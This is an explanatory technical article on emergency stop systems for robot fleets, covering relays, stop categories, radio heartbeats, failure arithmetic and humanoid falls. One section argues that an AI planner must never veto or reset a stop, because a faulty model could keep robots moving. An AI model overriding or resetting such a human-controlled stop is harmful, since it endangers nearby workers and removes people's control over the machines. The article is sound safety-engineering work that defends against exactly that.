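# Emergency stop signals for fleets of AI-controlled robots

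## What an emergency stop does and what a fleet adds

An emergency stop lets a person halt a dangerous machine with a single action, usually pressing a large red button. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued its first standard on the function in 1996, written for single machines. Stopping a fleet of robots is harder because one action has to reach many machines that move about, differ in build and are controlled by software that may itself be the source of the danger. In some fleets that software includes an AI planner, a model (often a language model) that chooses what the robots do next.

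### One arm and one red button

An industrial robot arm has a controller, a computer that turns a program into movements of the motors. In the simplest design, the red emergency stop button works without the controller. Contacts behind the button are wired to a safety relay, a device that only monitors such contacts and switches when they open or close. The relay keeps current flowing through the coils of the contactors, which are heavy switches in the motors' power supply. When a worker hits the button, the contacts open, the relay cuts the coil current, the contactors spring open and the motors lose power. *Emergency switching off circuit*, by the safety relay maker Pilz, describes this as the general pattern, with one or more buttons acting through a relay.

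An emergency stop has two of each critical part. In a wiring example from a controller manual, ManualsLib's *Example Applications*, the button has two channels and a safety module cuts the supply to two contactors. If a contact inside the button fails, or its supply lines short together, the stop still works and the module detects the fault within a set time.

The machine can move only while current flows through this circuit, and it stops when the current is lost. Eaton, which makes electrical switchgear, calls this the closed-circuit principle. The mobile robot maker MiR uses it too. In MiR's *Emergency stop*, the robot can run while its stop inputs carry 24 volts and halts when they drop to zero. A cut cable or a loose plug therefore stops the robot just as pressing the button does. If the button instead had to send a current to stop the robot, a broken wire would go unnoticed until somebody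 needed the button. The drawback of the closed circuit is an occasional nuisance stop, when the robot halts without any real danger. The circuit also doesn't protect against every fault. MiR warns that a button that has been pressed too many times may fail to stop the robot.

Cutting the power makes a machine safe only if the machine is harmless without power. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide to safe control systems from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the example of vertical axes, which need a mechanical brake because gravity still pulls them down after the motor loses power. A walking robot has a similar problem, since its whole body can fall.

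### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. The definitions below follow *Stop Categories*, by the robot arm maker Universal Robots.

| Stop category | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Power goes off at once | A worker hits the button and the contactors cut the supply to the arm's motors |
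| 1 | The drives bring the machine to a controlled halt, then power goes off | An arm swinging a heavy part slows down under motor control, stands still and then loses power |
| 2 | The drives bring the machine to a controlled halt and power stays on | An arm pauses between two parts while its motors hold it in position |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1. The summary that accompanies ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the current edition of ISO 13850, lists these two and leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, says that category 2 is for changing the operating mode and may not be used to stop a machine when there is danger. Category 2 leaves the drive powered, so one faulty command can make the motor move again.

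A category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts, but a heavy arm may coast or drop what it holds. A category 1 stop can halt the same arm sooner and more gently if the drives keep working during the stop. *How machines stop in emergency situations*, an article in the trade magazine Control Design, treats the emergency button as category 1 only, which is narrower than ISO's rule. ABB, another maker of robot arms, lets the installer select either category, according to ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*. ISO asks for a stop "in an appropriate manner, without creating additional hazards", a requirement that matters much more for a drone or a car.

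### Latching, reset and the limits of the button

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to latch, meaning that it lasts until somebody resets it by hand at the device, and no start command may take effect before then. If the stop ended when the button was released, the controller, which still holds an unfinished program, could restart the machine while the person who pressed the button was inside the cell pulling a colleague free. The reset must not set the machine moving. It only permits a restart, which takes a separate action. ISO (2006) introduced the requirements for manual reset and mechanical latching of the button in the standard's second edition.

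The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes an accident that shows the danger latching removes. A service worker wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning it restored the sensor's signal, and the robot resumed its programmed path and struck him. The accident involved a sensor signal, not an emergency stop, but the same thing can happen with any stop that ends by itself when its trigger ends.

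*Dual-channel Emergency Stop and Cable-pull Switch* (ManualsLib, 2017) describes a safety module that restores power after a stop only once someone has released the emergency stop button and the pull-cord switch, a feedback circuit has confirmed that both contactors opened, and someone has pressed and released the start button. A contactor that has welded shut therefore blocks the restart. The same page mentions a wiring variant with automatic start, so whether someone has to press the start button depends on the installer.

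ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids its use as a substitute for guards and other safety functions. The button works only after a person has seen the danger, understood it and reached the button, and a fast robot arm can injure someone well before then. A fence protects people even if nobody notices the danger. So does a protective stop, which a safety sensor or safety controller starts automatically, for instance when someone steps through a light curtain. OSHA ranks the class of measures that includes emergency stops low in its order of preference and says they should not be the primary protection for any hazard that starts out at medium risk or above. Pressing the button also does not make it safe to climb in and repair the machine. That work requires lockout, which means isolating the energy source and physically locking it off.

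### How often a stop may fail

Engineers call a stop safety-rated when they have designed and assessed it to a functional safety standard that limits how often it may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure is a fault that leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it. Two scales are in use. ISO 13849-1 has Performance Levels (PL) from a to e, and the IEC standards have Safety Integrity Levels (SIL), of which machinery uses 1 to 3. Both rest on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, and DGUV sets them side by side:

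| Rating | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour | In plain terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PL d, SIL 2 | From 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ | Fewer than one in a million hours (about 114 years of continuous running) |
| PL e, SIL 3 | From 10⁻⁸ to just under 10⁻⁷ | Fewer than one in ten million hours |

The designer determines the level a function needs from how bad the injury could be, how often and how long people are near the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. If the hazard could kill someone who is often nearby and cannot avoid it, the function needs the highest level.

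These ratings cover the whole chain from the button to the contactors. The failure rates of the parts add up, so a very good button cannot make up for a poor relay. Each rating applies to one machine, and a fleet multiplies the exposure by the number of robots. The ratings also leave out nuisance stops. A robot that halted every ten minutes for no reason could still be rated PL e, because none of those halts is a dangerous failure.

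A low failure rate also doesn't help if the design is wrong. DGUV separates random failures, such as a worn contact, from systematic ones, which come from mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or operation and can be fixed only by changing the design or the procedure. In its example, a control system has two ordinary industrial controllers, one backing up the other, and a voltage surge in their shared supply can disable both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards together. Two-channel designs must score at least 65 of 100 points on a list of countermeasures against such failures. The list covers the channels inside one machine's control system, but in a fleet, a common-cause failure can also affect several machines.

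### From one machine to many

Mobile robots can carry their own stop buttons and closed circuits, but each button stops only the robot it is on. A signal to stop the whole fleet has to go by radio, because wires can't connect robots that are moving around. Radio messages can be lost, blocked by a steel rack or drowned out by another transmitter, faults that a cable mostly avoids. OSHA lists radio-frequency interference among the sources of control errors in robots, and notes that the safety-related parts of a control system have to meet stricter requirements for design and testing.

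With a fleet, the designer also has to decide which robots each button stops. ISO calls this the span of control and says that, as a rule, each device should cover a whole machine. ISO also allows a span that covers a group of machines, or only a section of one if stopping everything linked together would create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly. The designer should consider what a person at the button can see. A worker in a warehouse aisle can see perhaps a dozen robots, while someone in a control room may command the whole fleet without seeing any of it directly. The designer should also mark the span at the button, preferably with a pictogram.

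ISO also has a rule that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. The rule is sensible for a robot arm in a cage, where the worst result is a spoiled part and some lost production. It is harder to follow with hundreds of vehicles on public roads, because stopping them all at once can have serious consequences and a careful operator will hesitate. The rule can work for a fleet only if the designers have thought through the consequences beforehand and given every machine a response that is safe wherever it is when the signal arrives.

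The right response to an emergency stop depends on the machine's safe state, the condition in which it does least harm. A low cart can brake and switch off. A walking robot may need power to stay upright or sit down, a drone has to land somewhere, and a driverless car that stops on a railway crossing is not safe. A single fleet-wide signal therefore has to mean "go to your safe state" rather than "power off", and each robot needs equipment on board to carry that out. That equipment is then part of the safety function and needs a rating like the rest of the chain. ISO 13850 does not apply to machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce, and some fleets come close to that exception.

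Robots in a fleet also share a radio network, a software release, and a fleet manager, the program that assigns tasks and routes. A single fault in any of these can prevent every robot from responding to the stop signal, or it can halt every robot at once when there is no danger. Measures against one of these outcomes tend to make the other more likely. The clearest example is the choice between stopping robots by command and stopping them when a heartbeat signal is lost.

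### Command or heartbeat

A stop command sent by radio works only if it reaches the robot. If the transmitter has no power, or a wall blocks the signal, the robot carries on with whatever it was doing. If robots acknowledge the command, the sender can tell which ones have not answered, but still cannot stop a robot that is out of reach.

The alternative applies the closed-circuit principle to radio. A transmitter sends a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals that permits motion. Each robot has a watchdog, a timer that restarts with every valid message and forces a stop if it runs out. Pressing the button ends the heartbeat, so the robots stop. A robot also stops if the transmitter fails, the channel is jammed or the robot moves out of range, just as a cut cable stops the arm by opening its circuit.

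The protection depends on how reliably pressing the button stops the heartbeat. If a server generates the messages in one process and reads the button in another, the second process can crash while the first keeps sending permission to move, even after somebody has pressed the button. The robot also keeps moving until the watchdog times out, so a long timeout increases the stopping distance, while a short one causes nuisance stops when the radio link is briefly interrupted. A pressed button and a failed access point both cut off the heartbeat, so the robot has to respond to them in the same way, which is a minor problem for a cart but a serious one for a drone in the air.

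Radio contact often returns within a second or so, and unless the robot latches its stop, the returning heartbeat will set it moving again, as the clean reflector did with OSHA's robot. Some designers will want the robot to latch only after a deliberate press and to restart automatically after a dropout, because walking round to reset two hundred carts is tedious. This is defensible only if the robot receives a trustworthy signal showing whether a press or a dropout caused the stop.

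### Why the planner's word does not count

DGUV divides a machine's control system into safety-related parts and the rest, which is usually much larger and runs normal operation. An AI planner belongs to the second group. It may well stop a robot when it detects a person in the way, which is useful, but that does not count as a safety function.

A safety rating needs a stated limit on dangerous failures, which engineers derive from parts with known lifetimes and known ways of failing. A language model's errors are systematic. They depend on the wording of an instruction or the look of a scene, so the same input can cause the same error in every robot that runs the model. Showing by testing alone that the model has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, in conditions that match real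 use. A new version of the model would put that result in doubt. The fault that makes a stop necessary may also lie in the planner, and a stop that passes through the planner could fail with it.

In the opinion piece *AI robots can go rogue*, AI safety researcher Barez (2026) also concludes that robots need safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", including a physical emergency brake. A planner's model may recognise dangers that no laser scanner can, such as a robot about to pour boiling water over a child's hand. This is a good reason to let the planner request stops, but not to let it veto or reset them. Under this arrangement, a planner's mistake can cause at most a nuisance stop.

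Taking control away from the planner does not stop the robot. A cart may keep rolling towards its last waypoint. For this reason, *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft from the company Wybe Labs, separates withdrawing an AI system's authority from physically stopping the robot. In its scheme, a collision or a breach of a force limit triggers the safety response regardless of the system's other scores. The scheme is a proposal without field results, but the distinction holds for any fleet.

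### Five questions for any fleet

The answers to five questions describe how a particular fleet stops, and usually where it is weak:

1. Who or what triggers the stop: a worker at a button, a sensor, a watchdog, a remote operator, a public authority?
2. By what path does the signal reach every machine, and does that path run through the fleet manager or the AI planner?
3. In what state does each machine end up, and is that state safe in the place where the machine happens to be?
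4. When a part of the chain fails, do the robots halt or carry on, and how many of them does the failure reach?
5. Who may reset the stop, and what do they have to check before anything moves again?

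## Warehouse robots stopped by one radio signal

A warehouse is probably the easiest place to stop a fleet of robots. The floor is flat, a cart that stops in place does little harm, and one company controls the building, the radio network and who enters. But the stop signal still has to travel by radio, and with several hundred robots, even small error rates in radio links and brakes matter.

### A cage with a switch on every door

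*Configurable Service Isolation Zones for Service of Equipment Employing Mobile Robots* (Coady, Fosnight and colleagues, 2019) describes a warehouse in which opening a door can stop every robot. It is a patent application from Alert Innovation, so it describes a design rather than a working site. Battery-powered robots carry bins through several levels of shelving at 6 to 10 metres per second, fast enough to kill a technician. Doors close off the storage structure, and each has a safety-rated switch.

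Each robot carries two controllers. One drives the robot along routes that it receives from the management control system, which is this warehouse's fleet manager. The other is a safety controller, which can shut down the drive motor whatever the route. It allows motion only while it receives a valid heartbeat from a central safety controller, which monitors the doors and the emergency stop buttons at the workstations. When someone opens a door, the stop works like this:

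1. The door switch opens and the central safety controller detects the change.
2. The central safety controller sends every robot a halt message in place of the normal heartbeat.
3. The safety controller on each robot carries out a category 0 or category 1 stop.
4. A robot that misses the halt message also misses the heartbeat, so it stops as well, only later.

The central safety controller can also cut the voltage on the charging rails behind the open door.

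Coady and colleagues suggest a heartbeat every few seconds. That is slow for step 4, since a robot at 6 m/s covers 18 metres in three seconds. The halt message therefore has to stop the robots quickly, and the missing heartbeat is a backup for robots the message didn't reach.

In this design, the heartbeat goes out to the robots, but they don't reply. If they did, the central safety controller could keep a door locked until every robot reported that it had stopped. Without replies, the controller can only wait for the time a working robot takes to stop before it unlocks the door, and it won't detect a robot with a broken brake. For planned repairs, the controller unlocks the door only after the shutdown is complete.

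The central safety controller is the weak point. If a fault makes it keep sending the heartbeat while a door is open, every robot keeps running. The application places this controller in the same master control system as the route planning and allows it to be software. Separate safety-rated hardware would be safer.

To restart the robots, the technician leaves, closes the doors and enters a resume command at a terminal. Someone may still be inside when the doors are closed. If two technicians went in, the first one out could restart the robots while the second is still in the aisle. Each technician should therefore carry a personal lock or key that prevents a restart until its owner has come out.

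### Wireless stops on sale

Several companies sell radio stops for mobile machines. The ratings, times and ranges in this table are the makers' own figures.

| Product | Rating | Response time | Range or number of machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cattron Safe-E-Stop | SIL 3 | 320 ms, "typical" | More than 100 m, up to five wearable buttons per machine receiver |
| Cattron Safe-D-Stop | PL d | Not stated | 180 m |
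| FORT Wireless E-Stop Pro | SIL 3 | Not stated | 200 m |
| Conductix-Wampfler Jay RadioSafe | SIL 3 and PL e | Not stated | "Unlimited" number of vehicles |

Cattron's *Cutting the Cord on Safety* describes the Safe-E-Stop as a button that a worker clips to a belt or vest. Its receiver is wired in series with the machine's existing emergency stop circuit and acts as one more stop button. FORT Robotics (2026) launched its wearable button in January 2026. According to Automated Warehouse's *FORT Robotics releases Wireless E-Stop Pro for industrial environments*, the button uses long-range Bluetooth, which FORT recommends for buildings crowded with other transmitters.

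Jay RadioSafe is meant for whole fleets. Hoist Magazine reports that a dedicated transmitter sends a continuous radio signal, which looks like the heartbeat principle. Conductix-Wampfler claims in *AMRs Fleet Safety* that some of the world's largest robot sorting systems rely on its equipment for emergency stops. The "unlimited" number of vehicles is plausible for a broadcast, since one signal uses the same airtime for a thousand receivers as for ten. Two-way contact, which would also show which vehicles have stopped, uses far more. If each of 500 robots gets its own message every 50 milliseconds, the network has to carry 10,000 messages a second, plus the replies.

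The missing response times matter because a stop designed to take two seconds can still be rated SIL 3. Cattron does give a response time, but it is a typical value, and a stopping distance has to allow for the worst case. Cattron also gives a certified "probability of failure" of 1,140 to 11,140 years. This is roughly the SIL 3 band converted from hours into years, so it gives a buyer little information beyond the rating itself.

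### What the standards require of a robot, a fleet and a user

ISO 3691-4 is the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, a class that includes autonomous mobile robots. The second edition, which ISO (2023) published, doesn't cover public roads or the added hazards of areas open to the public. ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute, lists what each truck needs for stopping:

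- an emergency stop function that conforms to ISO 13850
- brakes that engage when the power fails or when the truck loses control of its speed or steering
- a carrying device that keeps the load in place during an emergency stop or a protective stop

The 2020 edition set PL d as the minimum for the emergency stop, the control of the brakes and the detection of people, according to Pilz's *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021). The testing company TÜV Rheinland counts 27 safety functions with minimum levels in that edition. A truck must stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person in its path, according to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021). The older European standard required only a signal that would let the brakes stop the truck. The 2020 edition does not cover people who step into the path from the side.

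The standard also divides the floor into zones. A restricted zone is an enclosed space meant to keep out unauthorised people, while a confined zone is meant to keep out everyone. The cage that Coady and colleagues describe resembles a confined zone until a technician opens the door. Pilz notes that trucks may go faster in restricted zones only after a detailed hazard analysis and extra protective measures. These summaries include no requirement for a radio stop that covers the whole fleet, so a site has to determine from its own risk assessment whether it needs one.

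The American standard, ANSI/A3 R15.08, divides duties by who carries them out. ANSI describes Part 1, from 2020, as the manufacturer's part. It covers the robot itself and was reaffirmed in 2026 without technical changes. Part 2, from 2023, covers robots adapted to a particular application and site, and fleets that operate as one system. Its requirements apply to integrating, configuring and customising them, according to Robotics 24/7's *Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Standard Now Available, A3 Announces at Pittsburgh Conference*. The trade association A3 (2026) published Part 3 in April 2026. It requires the user to keep the risk acceptable by assessing risks and managing changes to the robots' application and surroundings.

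Part 3 may matter most for a radio stop. Even if nobody changes the safety system, a new steel rack can block a signal that was strong when the integrator tested it, and 200 extra robots can slow the network.

### How a safety message crosses an untrusted network

Warehouse Wi-Fi loses, delays and repeats messages, and it wasn't designed to a safety standard. *Safety Integration in Mobile Machines* (Kraus, 2026) explains the usual solution, called the black channel, in which engineers assume the network is unreliable and build all the protection into the messages and the devices at either end. Kraus works for HMS Networks, which sells this kind of equipment. He names two standard protocols, CIP Safety and PROFIsafe, that can carry safety signals over ordinary Wi-Fi at up to SIL 3 or PL e.

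A heartbeat that permits motion needs four checks:

- **Sequence number.** Each message has the next number in a series. If an access point resends an old message, the number is wrong and the message can't renew the permission.
- **Time limit.** The robot accepts a message only if it arrives soon enough after the controller sent it.
- **Sender identity.** The message has to come from the controller responsible for this robot, and not from the one in the building next door.
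- **Checksum.** The sender calculates a number from the contents of the message, and the robot repeats the calculation. If interference has changed the contents, the two results almost always differ. A good 32-bit checksum lets through about one in four billion randomly garbled messages.

The robot discards a message that fails any check. In the design by Coady and colleagues, a failed verification stops the robot, just as a missing heartbeat does. Other designs tolerate a few bad or missing messages in a row.

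The time limit is the easiest of the four to get wrong. Suppose a congested access point delays every message by two seconds. The messages still arrive every 50 milliseconds, in the right order, undamaged and from the right sender, so a simple watchdog timer never expires. But when someone presses the button, the robot keeps moving for two more seconds. A time stamp in each message exposes the delay, provided the clocks at both ends agree. Alternatively, the robot can send a number that the controller must return in its next heartbeat, and time the round trip on the robot's own clock.

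Kraus argues that a poor network reduces availability but does not compromise the integrity of the safety signal. He has a product to sell, but the argument holds as long as all four checks work. The network can block permission to move, but it is very unlikely to create a valid permission by accident. A checksum does not protect against deliberate forgery, because an attacker can calculate one too.

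### From the button to standstill

A robot's stopping distance has two parts. During the response time t it continues at its speed v, and then it brakes at a deceleration a:

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 2 m/s, a robot travels 0.64 metres during a response time of 320 milliseconds. Braking at 2 m/s² adds 1.0 metre, so it travels 1.64 metres in total after somebody presses the button. If that person needs one second to see the danger and reach the button, the robot travels another 2 metres before the press, more than it travels afterwards.

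A robot's speed affects its stopping distance more than the radio link does. ISO 3691-4 limits a truck to 0.3 m/s when its detection of people is off in one of the situations that TÜV Rheinland tabulates. With the same radio link and brakes, a truck at that speed would stop within about 12 centimetres, compared with about 11 metres at 6 m/s and about 28 metres at 10 m/s. The robots in the patent application may well brake harder than 2 m/s², but a cage is the sensible choice at 6 or 10 m/s.

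A radio stop is also too slow to protect someone who steps in front of a robot. Kraus puts the delay on wireless networks at well over 100 milliseconds and recommends combining remote stops with faster local ones from the robot's own scanners and safety controller. The fleet-wide signal is for dangers the scanners can't detect, such as a collapsing rack, a fire, or a fleet manager that sends robots into an aisle where people are working.

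### Stops without a danger

In a large fleet, lost heartbeats can cause frequent nuisance stops. Suppose the controller sends a heartbeat every 50 milliseconds, each message has an independent 1% chance of being lost, and a robot stops after four misses in a row. Each robot should receive 72,000 messages an hour, and the chance of losing four particular messages in a row is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. Each robot therefore makes a nuisance stop about once every 1,400 hours.

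That robot's stops would be rare enough to tolerate, but a fleet of 500 has about 0.36 such stops an hour, or roughly one every three hours. If one lost link stops all the robots, the whole warehouse halts unnecessarily about eight times a day.

The number of misses that a robot tolerates makes a great difference:

| Misses in a row before a stop | Longest wait after the last valid message | Travel in that time at 2 m/s | Nuisance stops among 500 robots |
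| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 150 ms | 0.3 m | One every 100 seconds |
| 4 | 200 ms | 0.4 m | One every 3 hours |
| 5 | 250 ms | 0.5 m | One every 12 days |

On these figures, an extra 10 centimetres of travel reduces nuisance stops a hundredfold, a trade most sites would accept. But the calculation assumes that messages are lost independently, and radio interference comes in bursts. When a forklift parks in front of an antenna, another transmitter starts up, or the robot moves from one access point to the next, several messages in a row are lost for the same reason.

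Even mild bursts of message loss greatly increase the number of nuisance stops. If the average loss stays at 1% but the chance of losing a message rises to 10% when the previous one was lost, runs of losses begin at 0.9% of messages, and one in a thousand of these runs reaches four. That gives 72,000 × 0.009 × 0.001, or about 0.65 nuisance stops an hour for each robot, some 900 times as many as before. A burst that lasts 300 milliseconds causes a nuisance stop in every row of the table, and it may cut off all the robots on one access point at once. An integrator should therefore measure how long the gaps in reception last, because the average loss is a very poor guide to their length.

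Whether one lost link should stop every robot depends on the link. A robot that loses its heartbeat signal stops itself, and the others can usually drive around it. But when a stop button loses its connection, every machine it covers has to stop, as if someone had pressed the button. Cattron's wearable buttons work this way. If one goes offline before its wearer deliberately unlinks it, for example because the battery runs out, the whole system halts. With 20 such buttons and the independent losses assumed above, the warehouse would halt about once every 70 hours instead of once every three.

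### Robots that carry on

A robot can also fail to stop when the signal is real. Suppose each of 1,000 robots fails to stop once in 1,000 signals, for instance because of a worn brake or a fault in its safety controller. The chance that all of them stop is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. There is also about a 37% chance that exactly one keeps moving, and a 26% chance that two or more do. For the whole fleet to stop 99 times out of 100, each robot can fail only about once in 100,000 signals.

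Whether one failure in 1,000 is realistic for a safety-rated robot depends on how long a fault stays hidden, because the ratings are per hour. At the weak end of PL d, a robot averages one dangerous failure in a million hours, so a fleet of 1,000 averages one about every six weeks. Suppose that only a test reveals these faults, and that each robot is tested once a year, with the tests spread over the year. On average, about four of the 1,000 robots are then unable to stop at any given time, and the chance that all 1,000 would stop is about 1%. If each robot's ability to stop is tested daily instead, that chance rises to about 99%. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that a brake test at the start of each day would help a large fleet more than a slightly better rating.

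All of this assumes that the robots fail independently, but a common-cause failure would affect many of them at once. If one software fault kept all 1,000 robots from stopping once in 1,000 demands, the average number of failures would be the same. The whole fleet would stop 99.9% of the time, and no robots would stop the other 0.1%.

A real fleet has both kinds of failure. If one in ten of each robot's failures has a shared cause, the chance that all the robots stop rises slightly, to about 41%. The chance that none stops rises from effectively zero (10⁻³⁰⁰⁰) to one in 10,000. A safety case that covers only single robots will not include this risk.

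Besides shared software and the central safety controller, a warehouse has less obvious causes of failure that can affect many robots at once. A wet floor lengthens the braking distance of every cart that crosses it. Cattron's product manager recommends a "copy-paste mechanism" for giving several vehicles the same configuration, which saves hours of work but also copies any wrong timeout to all of them. Testing the robots one at a time would not reveal a central controller that keeps sending permission after a door opens. To find that fault, someone has to open a door and check that every robot has stopped.

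### One zone or the whole site

The system can stop the whole site without knowing where the robots are, but to stop only one zone, it must know which robots are in it. An earlier design that Coady and colleagues discuss tracks the robots with sensors, then disables those inside the zone and any whose position is unknown. They object that the tracking would have to meet PL d, which is "very difficult to achieve, and even more difficult to verify". This objection is strong because disabling robots whose position is unknown helps when the tracking system has lost a robot, but not when it records one in the wrong aisle.

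Their own solution is to close off the service zone with physical guards. Before a long repair, the robots finish their tasks and park elsewhere, and the central safety controller halts the whole site. The technician then fits plates, rods or chains across every opening a robot could use to enter the zone. Each guard can have a safety-rated switch. Once all the switches show that the guards are closed, the heartbeat resumes and the robots work around the zone. For jobs of less than 5 or 10 minutes, the technician skips the guards and the site stays halted. Less urgent jobs can wait until the end of the day.

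This works for planned repairs, where there is time to fit guards. In an emergency, a stop limited to one zone needs boundaries that are already in place, such as permanent fences. If robots can't leave their enclosure and obey only that enclosure's heartbeat signal, pressing a button there stops exactly those robots, with no need to track them. The trade association MHI, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, also argues that fenced zones simplify audits and emergency planning. It concedes that the industry has spent a decade promoting mobile robots for their freedom to roam.

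Suppose a site divides its 500 robots into ten fenced zones of 50, and losing one robot's link stops only that robot's zone. If links are lost independently, as assumed earlier, each zone has a nuisance stop about every 28 hours. The site still has one every three hours, but each stop halts 50 robots instead of 500.

A fire, a faulty fleet manager, or a missing technician who could be in any aisle still calls for stopping the whole site. A worker in an aisle may not be able to tell these from a local danger, so a button on the warehouse floor should stop at least everything that could reach the people near it. Separate buttons in the control room and at the main doors can stop the rest.

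Restarting is also easier by zone. Conductix-Wampfler advertises a fast restart of the entire fleet once the problem is solved, but a person resetting 500 robots from a desk depends on what others report. Someone resetting 50 can walk round the enclosure first. After a site-wide stop, it makes sense to restart one zone at a time, once somebody has checked it.

Stopping the whole site also leaves carts wherever they are. Pilz warns against vehicles stopping at emergency exits, and a loaded cart with its brakes on may be hard to push away. The fleet manager could move the carts clear before they stop, but the fleet manager may be the part that has failed. Planning routes that never cross an exit is safer, even if the routes are longer.

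## Walking robots that fall when power is cut

A two-legged robot falls over when its power is cut, because it stays upright only while a computer measures its lean many times a second and corrects it with the motors. Engineers call this dynamic stability. A warehouse cart has static stability, which needs no control, so it stays where it is when its power goes off. An emergency stop that removes power from a standing humanoid robot (one with a roughly human shape) creates a new danger by making it fall.

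### Why standing takes power

A robot standing still keeps its balance as long as its centre of mass is above the area its feet enclose on the floor. When it stands on one foot, that area is no bigger than the sole. Most humanoids also need current to hold their knees and hips in position, so their legs fold when power is cut.

Locking the joints would not prevent the fall. In the simplest model, the robot tips about its foot like a rigid pole, and its lean grows with a time constant of

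τ = √(h / g)

where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 0.9 metres, τ is 0.3 seconds, and a lean of 2 degrees grows to 20 degrees in about 0.9 seconds. The top of a 1.7-metre pole hits the floor at about 7 m/s. A robot whose joints fold lands more slowly, but some humanoids weigh around 90 kilograms, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished.

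A category 0 stop makes the robot fall wherever it is. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, warns in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop, because the robot can no longer catch itself. A category 1 stop is safe if the robot sits, kneels or lies down before the power goes off, but if it only stands still, it falls once the power is cut. A category 2 stop would let the robot remain standing under power, which is the state it can reach soonest, but ISO 13850 does not allow category 2 for emergency stops.

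### A work cell built to find the gap

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, by Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, calls this problem the fail-passive gap. A fail-passive machine reaches its safe state by losing power, and stays there without energy or computation. Machinery standards assume that a machine can do this. In the feasibility study, published in August 2026, the team surrounded a humanoid with certified safety equipment to find exactly where the established methods stop working.

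The robot, a Unitree G1 EDU, carries a one-inch cube between two stations in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side. The light curtain is the main protection and the emergency stop button supplements it. Both act through the same chain:

1. The light curtain or the button signals a fail-safe input module.
2. A safety controller reads the input, latches the stop and sends a stop message over industrial Wi-Fi, using the PROFIsafe protocol.
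3. A software controller on the robot's own computer receives the message and orders the balancing software to halt.
4. The balancing software brings the robot to a stand and keeps it there with the motors on.

If the connection fails, PROFIsafe's watchdog triggers the same halt within 192 milliseconds. After any stop, somebody has to clear the open side or release the button, then acknowledge the stop on an operator panel.

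The chain contains no relay or contactor. Ding and colleagues compare it with a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines, in which two contactors cut the power. The design's probability of a dangerous failure per hour is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ for the detection, 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ for the controller and 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ for the contactors. The total, about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, is better than PL e requires. In the humanoid cell, the radio link, the robot's computer and the balancing software replace the contactors. Nobody has established a failure rate for that part of the chain, so the whole chain has no rating.

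Putting the software controller on the robot gives engineers a standard industrial interface next to the balancing software. But the controller isn't safety-rated, because the robot's computer isn't. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this and place the gap at the handover from the controller to the balancing software. The arrangement also risks a common-cause failure, because the robot's watchdog runs on the same computer as the balancing software. If that computer freezes, the robot can lose both its balance control and the timer that should stop it.

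Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the standing halt to a category 1 stop. By the usual definitions it looks more like category 2, because the power stays on after the robot comes to rest. If so, the button in this cell doesn't meet ISO 13850. The team leaves the classification open until someone verifies whether and when the robot removes power.

### Stopping too hard

A walking robot can fall if it stops too abruptly, so it has to stop as quickly as possible while staying within what its balance controller can recover from. Ding and colleagues find no equivalent constraint in the machinery standards.

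How quickly a walking robot can stop depends on where it is in its stride. With both feet on the floor, it can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step and put the foot down at the capture point, the spot where a step brings the body to rest. In the simple model above, this spot is v × τ ahead of the centre of mass, or 30 centimetres for a robot walking at 1 m/s. The stop signal can arrive at any point in the stride, so a safety calculation has to assume it arrives at the worst one.

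The robot can also lose its balance during the stop or long after it because of a software fault, a lost sensor, a motor at its limit or a hard push. Ding and colleagues recommend limiting the walking speed and treating such faults as fall hazards that need physical protection. They also discuss a neural network that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it loses that ability. This could prevent some falls, but the network gives a probability learned from data, which is not the kind of failure rate a certifier needs.

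### A second to stop, and twelve tests

The study splits the response time into stages:

| Stage | Time | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light curtain detects an intrusion | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configuration |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Radio message arrives | 30–39 ms, with a watchdog limit of 192 ms | Measurement and configuration |
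| Robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | Video measurement |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, but that total assumes the 39-millisecond radio delay. If the message is lost and the robot has to wait for its watchdog, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds, which is the safer figure to plan with.

The response time determines how far the light curtain must be from the robot. The standard for this, ISO 13855, uses the formula

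S = K × T + C

where K is a person's approach speed (1.6 m/s for walking), T is the total stopping time and C is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can reach through before the curtain detects it. With T at 1.1 seconds, the distance is 1.8 metres plus C. With 1.3 seconds it is about 2.1 metres plus C, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. A robot walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s adds another 0.65 metres. A faster radio would hardly help, since removing the normal delay altogether would save only about 6 centimetres.

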